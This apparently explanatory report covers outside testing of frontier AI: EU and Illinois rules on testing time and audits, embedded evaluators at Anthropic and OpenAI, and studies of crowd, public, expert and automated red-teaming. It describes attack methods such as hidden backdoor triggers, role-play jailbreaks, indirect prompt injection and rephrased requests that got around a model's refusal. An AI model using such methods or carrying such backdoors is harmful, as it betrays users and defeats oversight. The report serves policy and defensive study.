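These duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025. Under the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026, for instance by demanding access to a model or ordering its recall. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

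The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains the EU's figure for testing time in its safety chapter, whose working-group chairs were Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake. Developers can sign the Code to help show that they comply, but signing is not conclusive proof, and they may demonstrate compliance by other means instead.

Signatories to the Code promise their evaluation teams enough time to design or adapt tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable minimum for all of this work, for most systemic risks and testing methods. This applies to the developer's own evaluators as well as to outsiders.

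Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues at one point call the 20 days a requirement, but the words "for example" and "most" in the Code make it weaker than that. A developer could argue that a familiar test on a slightly improved model needs less time. It would be harder to argue that three days is enough for a much more capable model, because signatories also agree to interpret the Code in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing serious risks.

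The Code is more specific about who should do the testing. Evaluators should understand both the technology and the risk, as shown, for example, by a relevant doctorate or equivalent experience, a published test method that others use, or three years' work in the field. They should have enough computing power to run long tests, run several at once and repeat them, and engineers who can find the software bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. The developer may take outside testers' word that they have enough staff.

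Signatories must bring in qualified independent evaluators in addition to their own, with two exemptions. Under one of them, a signatory may do without independent evaluators if it searched early and found nobody suitable, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days (separate from the other 20-day period). It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

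The other exemption is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed or, in some cases, one on the market before the Code. The developer must show that it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question. The new model also mustn't score higher on good, quick benchmarks, apart from small increases that add no material risk, and the developer must know of no other difference that would make it more dangerous. A small update could meet these conditions. The exemption applies to one risk at a time, so a model clearly better at hacking than its predecessor would not be exempt for cyberattacks but might be for other risks.

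The exemption depends heavily on benchmarks. If the old model already scores close to the maximum, as Mythos Preview did on many of Anthropic's tests, a more dangerous successor may not score noticeably higher. The Code requires developers to leave a wide safety margin for such uncertainty but doesn't specify how wide.

The 20 days apply to the full risk assessment, which a developer must complete before it puts a model on the market and repeat after certain changes. During training, the developer can use quicker automated checks that don't have to meet the same conditions. So it's unclear whether the 20 days apply to a test such as Anthropic's 24-hour check of Mythos Preview before staff began to use it.

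### A standard from the testers

Independent evaluators have also written a standard for themselves, AEF-1, through an association called the AI Evaluator Forum. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) summarises its minimum conditions. Evaluators should have enough access to the system, enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time, and the freedom to choose their methods and present their own results. AEF-1 gives the same figure as the Code, at least 20 business days, but describes it as "often necessary" when the system is substantially new.

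AEF-1 is voluntary and commits the testers who adopt it, but the companies decide how long those testers get. SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, tested GPT-5.5 for eight days. That isn't necessarily a breach, because "often" allows exceptions and GPT-5.5 may not count as substantially new. SecureBio promises to publish how long it had access and how any shortage of time or access probably affected its judgement. Readers can then give a rushed assessment less weight, but disclosure doesn't give SecureBio more time to test.

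A standard like this helps people who have already been invited to test. Adan and colleagues studied 12 African evaluation projects and the roles of ten government institutes in three joint testing exercises. Groups that designed tests without controlling the computing power, money or model access behind them were at most partly independent. In a 2025 exercise, Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote tasks about fraud and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran the models. The sample of projects is small and includes only those with enough documentation. A group that depends on a company's computing credits has to stop testing when the credits run out, and it may not be able to repeat the test on the next model.

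### The Illinois audit law

Illinois has enacted the first state law that makes large AI developers hire an independent auditor every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), on July 6, 2026. Laws in California and New York generally rely instead on what developers disclose about themselves, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

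The Illinois law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but developers won't need a published safety framework or an audit until January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Both requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations.

The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the version Pritzker signed, requires the framework to describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. These are risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must also explain how the company reviews its risk assessments before it releases a model or uses it extensively internally. METR wants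 tests to happen at the earlier point, before extensive internal use. With each new model, the company must publish a summary of how far outside evaluators were involved.

The auditor's job is to check whether the company has complied with these provisions, not to attack the model. The provisions set no minimum testing time. If a company's framework promised outside testers three days with each model and they got three days, an auditor would have little ground to object to the length. An auditor could still catch a company that promised a month but gave a week.

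Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For the smallest company the audit rule covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. A developer that expects to lose more than that by delaying a launch has little financial reason to fear the fine, although it may care about the publicity.

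### How practice compares with the 20-day figure

METR's access to GPT-5 came closest to the Code's 20 working days. It lasted 17 weekdays if counted from METR's first checkpoint to its preliminary results, or 20 if it continued until the day before release. UK AISI had three days with Claude Opus 4.6, which is 15% of the recommended time, and most other windows were between a quarter and half of it. In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, using only public information, found no company that appeared to have given outsiders more than 20 business days.

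This doesn't show that any company broke a rule. Five of the thirteen windows were for models released before the EU's duties began. For the later ones, a company could point to the word "example", or argue that its model was similarly safe to an older one. It could also argue that one outside group's window isn't the whole evaluation, since its own staff may have worked on the model for much longer. That last argument is only a partial defense, because the Code says outsiders should have adequate time too.

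All thirteen testing windows also closed before the Commission could enforce anything, so we can't use them to judge whether the threat of enforcement makes companies give testers more time. The first useful evidence will come from models released after August 2, 2026, if their developers or testers publish the testing dates.

These provisions on testing time and audits don't apply to the retailer with the returns chatbot. The Code's safety chapter is for developers of the most capable models and doesn't cover the products that other companies build on them. The Illinois audit rule applies only to large companies that train such models. The retailer can give its own testers as little time as it likes unless its contracts or other laws require more.

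## Company staff, outside testers and what each may see

What testers find depends on who they are, how much of the system they can see, and how long they have. Employees of the developer can read the training code and ask the colleagues who wrote it how it works, but they are testing something their employer wants to sell. Most outsiders can only send the model questions and read its answers.

### Four kinds of tester

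A developer's internal red team knows the system best. It can start on the first checkpoint, continue after release, and retry the attacks that worked on the previous model. But it isn't independent. An employee who finds a serious fault a week before launch has to take it to managers who want the launch to go ahead. Team members may also share the assumptions of the colleagues who designed the safeguards. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, don't count a company's internal audit department as independent, even if it has some separation from the product teams.

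Developers hire contractors for skills their staff lack, or for extra hands in a busy period. A biosecurity specialist may spot a danger in a lab protocol that a machine learning engineer would miss. But contractors start with less knowledge of the system, and much of what they learn may leave with them when the contract ends. Those who hope for another contract also have a reason to please the client. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites research on early audits in which the developer chose and paid the supposedly external assessor, set the scope, and could sometimes veto the publication of bad results. It adds that such conditions can favour quick, scalable methods over slower studies of how people use a system.

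Independent research groups such as METR and Apollo Research choose more of their own methods. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, outside teams ran open-ended tests of GPT-5 on subjects such as deception and hacking ability and drew their own conclusions. A group that works with several developers can also compare them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI answered a detailed METR questionnaire about their internal use of AI and let METR publish its report without needing their approval.

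Outside testing groups need a reputation for honesty, which gives them a reason to report bad news. But they depend on developers' goodwill for access, and sometimes for money, so a group that embarrasses a company may worry about losing access to the next model. That worry doesn't always deter them. Apollo, for example, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

Government institutes don't need the developer's money, and some of their staff know things about weapons or national security that a company can't easily find out. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how US CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, learned how the system was put together, and attacked it again after release. CAISI found two new vulnerabilities. Its team at first thought they were useless to an attacker, then found a way to exploit them by combining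 conventional hacking with an attack on the AI agent. A team with only one of those skills might have dismissed the vulnerabilities.

UK AISI worked with OpenAI over a longer period on safeguards against biological misuse. TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports weekly meetings, access to model versions with some protections removed, and more than a dozen vulnerability reports. A one-week test before launch allows much less continuity. Both accounts come from OpenAI, which had a strong incentive to present the partnerships as a success but is unlikely to have invented flaws in its own products.

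Brundage and colleagues would still rather have private auditors do most of the testing, while governments set the rules and punish negligent auditors. They argue that governments struggle to hire and retain enough specialists and to keep up with new models, and that one institution shouldn't hold too much power over AI. Developers in these partnerships also give government institutes access voluntarily, so the institutes need their cooperation much as METR does.

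### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

With black-box access, a tester sends inputs to a model and reads the outputs, sometimes including the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model, such as the probability of each possible next word or some of its internal activity. It can also include fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the tester's own examples. With white-box access, the whole model is open to testers, who can read and change its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) and use gradients, which show how small changes would affect the result.

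If a model refuses to explain how to make a virus more infectious, a black-box tester can't easily tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. If the developer provides a helpful-only version, testing that would partly answer the question. A grey-box tester can fine-tune the model to answer such questions. If a small amount of training on harmless examples produces an expert answer, the model probably already had the knowledge. A white-box tester can also look for signs of that knowledge in the model's activations, whatever the model writes.

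A backdoor is a behaviour that somebody has trained into a model and that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears in the input. Probably only white-box testers would find one. Suppose the model behind the retailer's chatbot approves any refund when a message contains a certain sequence of four words, but behaves normally in every ordinary test. If each word could be any of 10,000, there are 10^16 possible sequences, and a program that tried a million a second would need about 317 years to try them all.

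A white-box tester can use gradients to search for inputs that push the model towards approving a refund, or look for odd patterns in its activations, instead of guessing. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues write that backdoors are very hard to detect from outside even for testers who have the full training data. White-box access makes detection easier but doesn't guarantee it, and a black-box tester might stumble on a simple trigger such as a date. Most of the evidence for white-box methods comes from models whose weights anybody can download. As of January 2026, the researchers knew of no outside evaluator who had tried them on a closed commercial model.

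The same paper groups the kinds of access into three levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

| Access level | What testers can do with the model | What the developer tells them | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box testing of checkpoints and helpful-only versions, with filters on or off; read the model's reasoning | The model's standing instructions, topics left out of the training data, a description of the safeguards | A minor update or a low-risk model |
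| AL2 | Grey-box testing, including fine-tuning, next-word probabilities and the filters' responses | Also how the developer ran its own tests | A large jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box testing, including activations, gradients and direct tests of the filters | Also a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts | An even bigger change, or a release that depends on the result |

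Even AL1 is more than most outsiders get. According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators have the same access as ordinary users, and only a few get earlier or deeper access. AL1 also includes at least 20 business days of testing, which outsiders rarely get.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues match their access levels to the EU Code's three standards for "appropriate" access, but this is their interpretation, because the Code doesn't say which access each standard requires. They think developers could offer AL2 now, which seems realistic because companies have already allowed fine-tuning, shared next-word probabilities and shown government testers how their filters scored particular messages, though not necessarily all in the same exercise.

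Information about a model and access to it are not substitutes. A tester who knows the model's standing instructions can check whether a refusal comes from them or from a lack of ability, but still can't search for a backdoor without access to the model's internals. A company may also share very little information. For one evaluation, OpenAI only attested that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results, which was useful to know but gave METR nothing to check.

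An operator who rents a model usually has less access than any of these testers. The retailer can't look inside the model, switch off the supplier's filters or try a helpful-only version. It has to rely on whoever had that access to find a fault like the refund backdoor.

### What developers want from outside testers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025) sets out the large developers' view that outside assessment complements a company's own safety work but can't replace it. In their view, outsiders can confirm the company's work by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning, test the model with their own methods, or supply expertise the company doesn't have.

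The forum thinks outside assessment is particularly valuable when a model has reached or is close to a dangerous level of ability, or when a company is using a new kind of safeguard. It also considers outsiders useful in specialised or classified fields. For a model well below the danger level, it suggests a limited check of the company's own work may be enough. Qualified testers are scarce, so it makes sense to use them where the danger is greatest.

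The company uses its own tests to decide how dangerous the model is, so if a faulty scaffold makes the model look weak, the company may conclude that it needs only a light outside check. A tester with different methods might have found the mistake. Repeating the company's tests may not help. The forum says that doing so can reveal errors in how the company ran them, but a test that measures the wrong thing will produce the same misleading result again unless the outsider also questions its design.

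The forum wants testers to prove they can keep secrets before they receive any information, and then to receive "only the minimum information necessary". It accepts that testers who use their own methods need more access to the model than those who review documents. But the company decides what is necessary, and it can't always know in advance which documents will matter.

### The case for audits

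Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep access to confidential information by default, and to check the whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes decisions about safety. They say companies are now "grading their own homework", and point to the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, a plane whose manufacturer did too much of its own certification.

A January 2026 paper on auditing AI companies describes four assurance levels, which indicate how far readers can trust an audit's conclusions. An AAL-1 audit takes a few weeks to a few months, and the auditors accept most of what the company tells them. They can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, but they would probably not discover that staff ignore a written policy. In an AAL-2 audit, which lasts months, the auditors interview staff and repeat some of the company's own tests. That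 could expose cherry-picked results, though the auditors might still miss a secret training run. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are meant to catch increasingly determined deception, and neither was feasible when the paper came out.

The paper recommends AAL-1 for all developers of the most capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It puts the cost at very roughly $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1 and $1 million or more for AAL-2.

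Giving auditors more access won't help if they are afraid to use it. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who get most of their income from a few large clients. They would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, limit how much an audit firm earns from any one client, and look for ways to pay auditors without making them dependent on the companies they audit. Many of the people who understand AI models best hold shares in AI companies, and banning them all could leave too few auditors, so the paper would let them contribute if they disclose their holdings and don't lead the audit.

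Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that would get more work if developers followed its advice. Developers, in turn, have an interest in fewer inspections, but neither interest makes either side's argument wrong. The two sides agree on a lot, including the need for expertise, independent judgement and tight security. They disagree mainly about who decides what outside testers may examine.

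### Working inside the company

In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators have access similar to an employee's, usually while working in the developer's offices. They can use its internal systems, read its documents and question its staff. Suppose a company's policy is to review every alert about an AI agent within an hour. An outsider can read the policy, but an embedded evaluator can also set off an alert, check the log to see when somebody looked at it, and ask the engineer on duty about any delay.

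Other industries have long had regulators stationed on site. According to Charnock, Williams and colleagues, the US nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant, and banking supervisors are permanently present at the largest American banks.

The first AI pilot was METR's three-week test at Anthropic in March 2026, in which one person found several previously unknown weaknesses. The test covered a small part of the company's activities, and METR and Anthropic had only tentative plans for a follow-up.

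The second was the investigation that METR and Redwood Research carried out in July and August into the Hugging Face break-in. They had planned to spend two days onsite at OpenAI but spent six, because the company agreed to two more visits to clear up questions and fill gaps in the information they had first received. They could study the records they were given, but they still couldn't look directly at data from the company's infrastructure. They also couldn't send questions to the model involved, so they couldn't test their explanations on it.

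CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes what appears to have been a separate exercise at OpenAI, made public in October. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher between July 21 and August 11. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They also found new weaknesses.

These exercises suggest that embedded evaluators can find weaknesses a company's own staff have missed. Nobody tested whether the same evaluators would have found less from outside. But some of the weaknesses depended on details of the companies' internal systems, so a remote tester with access only to the model would have had little chance of finding them.

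### What the two chief executives promised

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting an outside review team with ongoing access. He promised the team desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's internal risk assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised evaluators "employee-like access".

Anthropic has given six METR researchers employee-level access, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. It has encouraged staff to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues working on the same risks. METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval, except for narrow categories of confidential information. Other outside groups get less access. SecureBio, for example, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission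 to publish.

Anthropic also chose Accenture, a consulting firm, as an embedded evaluator, and that choice is harder to defend. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic pays for this work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may do careful work, but it has more to lose than METR does from a dispute with Anthropic.

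OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire give much narrower access than Altman promised. Transluce, which will check the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, has about six weeks for its first assessment. Apollo's agreement covers particular models, periods and claims. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold material for security reasons or to protect trade secrets, but not because the material looks bad.

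Apollo can interview only employees whom OpenAI has approved. None of the four groups can read the company's internal chat, as Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Employees who talk freely can point out what evaluators have overlooked, and evaluators can learn from chat logs what staff worry about among themselves. thezvi also objects that none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

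OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. The agreements do give outsiders access they rarely get, including to training data and checkpoints from unreleased models. They are an improvement on a week of black-box testing, though they fall short of what Altman promised.

### Trade secrets, security and staff time

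Developers worry that an evaluator will learn how they train their models and take that knowledge to a rival. Embedded evaluators may also overhear conversations unrelated to their work. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest seating evaluators away from unrelated projects, giving them only the permissions their task requires, and making them wait before they can join a competitor. They point out that an ordinary employee can often go straight to a rival, so an evaluator who has to wait might be the smaller risk.

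However, a waiting period doesn't deal with evaluators who visit several developers. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its staff could pass on an idea without meaning to. METR could send different people to each company, but it would need enough qualified people.

Computer security is one reason to have outside testers work onsite. A remote tester with deep access needs credentials that work over the internet, and a thief who stole them might be able to copy the model's weights. At OpenAI, the METR and Redwood researchers used company devices that never left the building, and an escort accompanied them. These measures make leaks less likely, but an escort may make employees less willing to speak frankly. A company that controls all the evaluators' notes and devices also has a lot of influence over what they can later prove.

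Technology can sometimes protect both sides' secrets. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing. The model's weights and AVERI's questions went in encrypted form into a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer that runs only code that both sides have approved. AVERI couldn't see the weights, and Google couldn't see the questions, which prevents a developer from training its model to pass the test. But AVERI used the enclave to put questions to a model and grade the answers, so the pilot doesn't show that the method would work for a white-box search for backdoors. An enclave also can't protect what an evaluator learns by talking to staff.

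An evaluator's notes could also end up in court. A US court once made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Assessments are voluntary, so a company can avoid this risk by refusing them. Evaluators can promise to warn the company about any demand for their notes and to ask the court to keep the material confidential, but they can't guarantee that the court will agree. A law that required every large developer to host evaluators would at least remove the advantage of refusing.

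Staff time is the easiest of these objections to answer. Vetting evaluators and setting up their computers takes work, but the company does much the same for every new employee. Charnock, Williams and colleagues expect the benefits to far outweigh the work. They haven't measured either, though preventing one break-in would justify onboarding many evaluators.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six evaluators can't audit a company of Anthropic's size and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Sending more would help, but few organisations can do this work, and every evaluator who moves into a developer's office has less time to test other companies' models before release.

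## Experts, crowd workers, the public and automated attackers

People who attack AI systems mostly find the kinds of failure they already know. A security specialist testing the retailer's chatbot would probably try to reach the customer database. A nurse would be more likely to notice bad advice to the shopper who has taken too many pills, and a Polish speaker might discover the invented returns policy just by asking about a return. In their review of earlier exercises, Feffer and colleagues distinguish testers who are experts at attacking AI from those who are experts in a subject such as medicine.

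It is harder to show that one group is better at red-teaming than another. For a fair comparison, both groups need the same time and the same model to attack, and the same person or program has to judge which attacks worked. Published comparisons rarely meet all three conditions.

### Crowd workers

Between November 2021 and June 2022, Anthropic paid 324 crowd workers in the United States to attack its language models. Crowd workers do small online jobs for many clients, and Anthropic hired most of these through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how the workers chatted with an AI assistant and tried to get it to say offensive or harmful things. They could choose their own topics or use a short list of suggestions. The assistant offered two replies to every message, and the worker picked the more harmful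 one. After each conversation, the workers rated their own success.

The crowd workers made 38,961 attacks and considered about 35% of them successful. Anthropic paid them at least $60,000, or roughly $1.50 an attack. It used some of the results to train a model that scores how harmful a reply is. By those scores, among the models Anthropic had trained with human feedback, larger ones were harder to attack. The workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size.

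The attacks were less varied than their number suggests. About 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of them. Some used a template, asking for an insulting term for one group after another. Anthropic paid the Mechanical Turk workers for each set of five conversations, so a worker who filled in a template earned more per hour than one who spent half an hour on a new idea.

The crowd's testing also left gaps. The models' training data included some Python code, but no worker asked them to write malicious software. Some workers asked for bomb-making instructions, but Ganguli and colleagues weren't sure these workers knew enough to judge the answers. Anthropic staff, testing informally, got offensive replies by asking a model to play a malevolent character, a method missing from the crowd's attacks.

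However, the staff had the advantage of knowing the models well, and the study doesn't report how long they spent or any independent grading of their attacks. The crowd clearly missed something, but that doesn't show that employees are better attackers.

### The public at DEF CON

In May 2023, the White House announced that leading developers would let the public attack their models at DEF CON that August. Visitors tested eight models over three days. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, took the event as the starting point for a wider study, published in 2025 by the research institute Data & Society. They observed three public red-teaming events and interviewed 26 people. The study's other sponsor, the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, had helped host the DEF CON event, but the study does not promote it.

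Singh and colleagues argue that a technology company's employees shouldn't decide alone what counts as acceptable behaviour for an AI system. They looked at exercises with community college students, local election officials, scientists and people with disabilities. An election official would immediately notice if a chatbot gave the wrong rule for postal votes, while a hacker might never think to check the rule.

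A wider group of testers may not agree on what is wrong. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures that showed Nazi-era German soldiers as people of several races. The usual explanation is that Google had added hidden instructions to users' requests so that pictures of chief executives, for example, wouldn't all show white men. Some testers would report a fault if every executive were a white man, and others would report the soldiers. Red-teaming can reveal both complaints, but somebody still has to decide how the model should behave.

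According to Singh and colleagues, public exercises teach people how these models fail but give them little influence over how companies build them, because participants can only test systems that already exist. The researchers recommend drawing on people's everyday experience of harm early in development. They also recommend that testers examine the organisation that builds a model and the setting where people will use it, as well as the model's answers. Because the study relies on interviews and observation, it cannot show whether the public found faults that the companies' own teams had missed.

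*Comparison requires valid measurement* cites Friedler and colleagues, who were more sceptical. Drawing on the 2023 event and earlier research, they concluded that red-teaming can't effectively assess the harms that arise when people use AI in social settings.

### What testers look for and what users complain about

In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues at Google (2024) compared the subjects that different kinds of testers had chosen. They sampled conversations from Anthropic's crowd workers, DEF CON visitors and their own paid testers, and added conversations that real users had flagged because a chatbot behaved badly. A program sorted all of these into 20 groups of similar conversations, and reviewers labelled each group. The table shows what share of each sample fell into five of the groups.

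| Subject | Anthropic's crowd workers | DEF CON visitors | Google's testers | Users' complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 30.1% |
| Software and image analysis | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0% | 13.5% |
| Help with malicious acts | 21.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Passwords and account security | 0.2% | 12.3% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Gender and race bias, especially about women | 3.7% | 1.2% | 25.5% | 2.1% |

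Nearly a third of the users' complaints were about advice and recommendations, which hardly came up in the testers' conversations. Some of the differences arose because Google's testers couldn't upload documents, as real users can, and were told to attack particular rules, including those on hate speech and stereotypes. Testers also had reason to spend more time on crime, because a bad recommendation is usually less serious than help with a crime.

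The figures don't show which group was best at finding faults, because the groups attacked different models in different years and their attacks were graded differently. But an operator whose chatbot mostly gives advice, like the retailer's, wouldn't learn much from any of the three exercises.

### Security specialists

In September 2025, the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box ran a ten-day contest with 11 challenges in which players had to manipulate an AI system's output or extract protected data. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025) report in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* that 504 people registered and 217 took part. About 98% of the active players solved the introductory task, but only about 34% solved the last one, which had several steps of defence.

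If a company had chosen three of the active players at random to test that last system, there is about a 29% chance that none of them could have broken it, and the company might then have thought it was safe. All the players had the same challenges and the same ten days, though not necessarily the same number of hours. The solve rates combine all players, so they don't show whether professional hackers did better than hobbyists.

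A person's profession can be a poor guide to their skill at red-teaming. Gray Swan, a company that tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, opened a public red-teaming contest called Arena in September 2024. The contest's best attacker was a lawyer from Melbourne, according to Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. Most AI systems in use then were chatbots, and someone good with words could do well. Contestants broke some Chinese open models within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever attackers usually succeeded within about a day.

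Gray Swan relaunched the contest in October 2026 for AI agents. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or a forum post. This takes much more technical skill than talking a chatbot into saying something it shouldn't. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work. Most amateurs would also have struggled with the vulnerabilities that US CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, which required conventional hacking as well as an attack on the agent.

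Fredrikson still thinks an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become fairly competent without years of experience. He needs new contestants, so he has a reason to be encouraging.

### Doctors and other subject experts

Subject experts can recognise bad answers that look fine to non-experts. For *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025) brought together 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals, with at least one expert in medicine and one in computer science at each table. The participants wrote 376 prompts based on realistic clinical work, and the researchers collected answers from four versions of ChatGPT, including one released after the event. Medically trained reviewers judged 20.1% of the 1,504 answers inappropriate, and about half of those contained invented or incorrect facts.

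The way a doctor phrases an everyday request could greatly change GPT-4's response. When asked directly whether it was acceptable to leave a patient's information in a public place, GPT-4 answered no. But when a tester asked for a letter telling a patient that he had brain cancer, to be left in the lobby of his office, it wrote the letter.

Newer models weren't always safer. GPT-3.5 gave acceptable answers to 81 prompts that at least one later version got wrong, so a hospital that upgrades its model can't assume that the old test results still apply.

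Chang and colleagues observed that the medical participants supplied realistic and ethically difficult cases, while the technical participants knew how to push the model to its limits. The study didn't measure either contribution. No table of participants consisted only of doctors or only of engineers, so we can't tell how much the doctors added.

*Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes a second workshop with the same limitation, held in August 2024 with 46 participants, 18 of them from clinical backgrounds. The participants worked in 12 groups for about two hours and could choose among four models. The organisers asked them to behave like well-meaning clinicians, since real doctors don't normally try to trick the software.

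The participants found 32 prompts that led to wrong or potentially harmful answers. One group gave GPT-4o the same spinal X-ray twice, labelled as before and after surgery, and the model described a significant improvement. An engineer could have thought of that test, but might not have noticed a problem when GPT-4o recommended a knee replacement for a 79-year-old woman whose symptoms pointed to other conditions, such as sciatica.

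Two to four months later, the organisers retried all the prompts on all four models. Many of the failures didn't reappear, in some cases even on the model where a group had first found them. Developers update their models often, and answers vary by chance, so a failure that disappears may come back. The groups recorded only bad answers, so we can't calculate a failure rate from the 32 prompts. We also can't compare the 32 with Chang's 376, which includes the prompts that every model handled well.

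Such workshops can't cover much of medicine. The 2024 event had no participants from many specialties. *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (2026) says that most medical red-teaming still examines isolated areas or uses small sets of prompts.

### People whom the harm targets

People who belong to a group often know the insults and stereotypes that others use against it, which might make them better at getting a chatbot to repeat that language. Weidinger and colleagues tested this in January 2024 with 225 paid testers, who produced 8,360 conversations with one Google model. When the instructions named a particular group, such as Black women, members of that group carried out half the attacks and non-members carried out the other half.

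The members got the model to break the rule they were attacking 26% of the time, compared with 29% for the others. If any broken rule counted, the members succeeded 41% of the time, compared with 35% for the others. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

This comparison is fairer than most because both sets of testers attacked the same model with the same kind of instructions, and people from the target group graded most of the conversations. Testers decided when to stop, so the time they spent on each conversation varied.

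Background mattered more for judging the answers. Graders from the target group said the model had broken the rule against hate speech in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for other graders. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. For the two rules together, the paper's text gives 45% and 30%, but its tables give the second figure as 38% or 39%, which fits the results for the separate rules much better.

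Graders from the target group were also more likely than outsiders to object to indirect references and supposedly flattering stereotypes, while outsiders seemed more likely to object when the model failed to challenge a user's offensive remark. These cases have no established correct answer, so a grader who flags more conversations isn't necessarily more accurate. But a team with no members of the target group will miss insults that only those members would notice.

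All the participants lived in the United States and attacked the model in English. The researchers had trouble recruiting enough non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men, so the study had gaps even though it was designed around this problem.

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) argues that people who face stereotypes can play a meaningful part in shaping AI by testing it. But the work can be hard on testers, who may have to spend the day writing insults about people like themselves.

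### Automated attackers

An automated attacker is usually another language model. It writes a prompt, the target model replies, and a third program judges whether the reply is harmful. In many systems the attacker then uses the result to improve its next prompt. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025) explains that automated attackers have become popular because they are cheaper than a panel of people. People can still guide the process, for example by choosing relevant attacks and discarding those unlikely to work.

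*Attack Atlas* (2024) reported that two well-known automated methods produced attacks that were too similar to one another and sometimes drifted from their goal. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so these weaknesses may be less serious now.

The largest comparison of manual and automated attacks comes from Crucible, a free website where players try to extract a secret from a protected AI system. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges over 400 days. Users who automated at least part of their attack on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for users who worked by hand.

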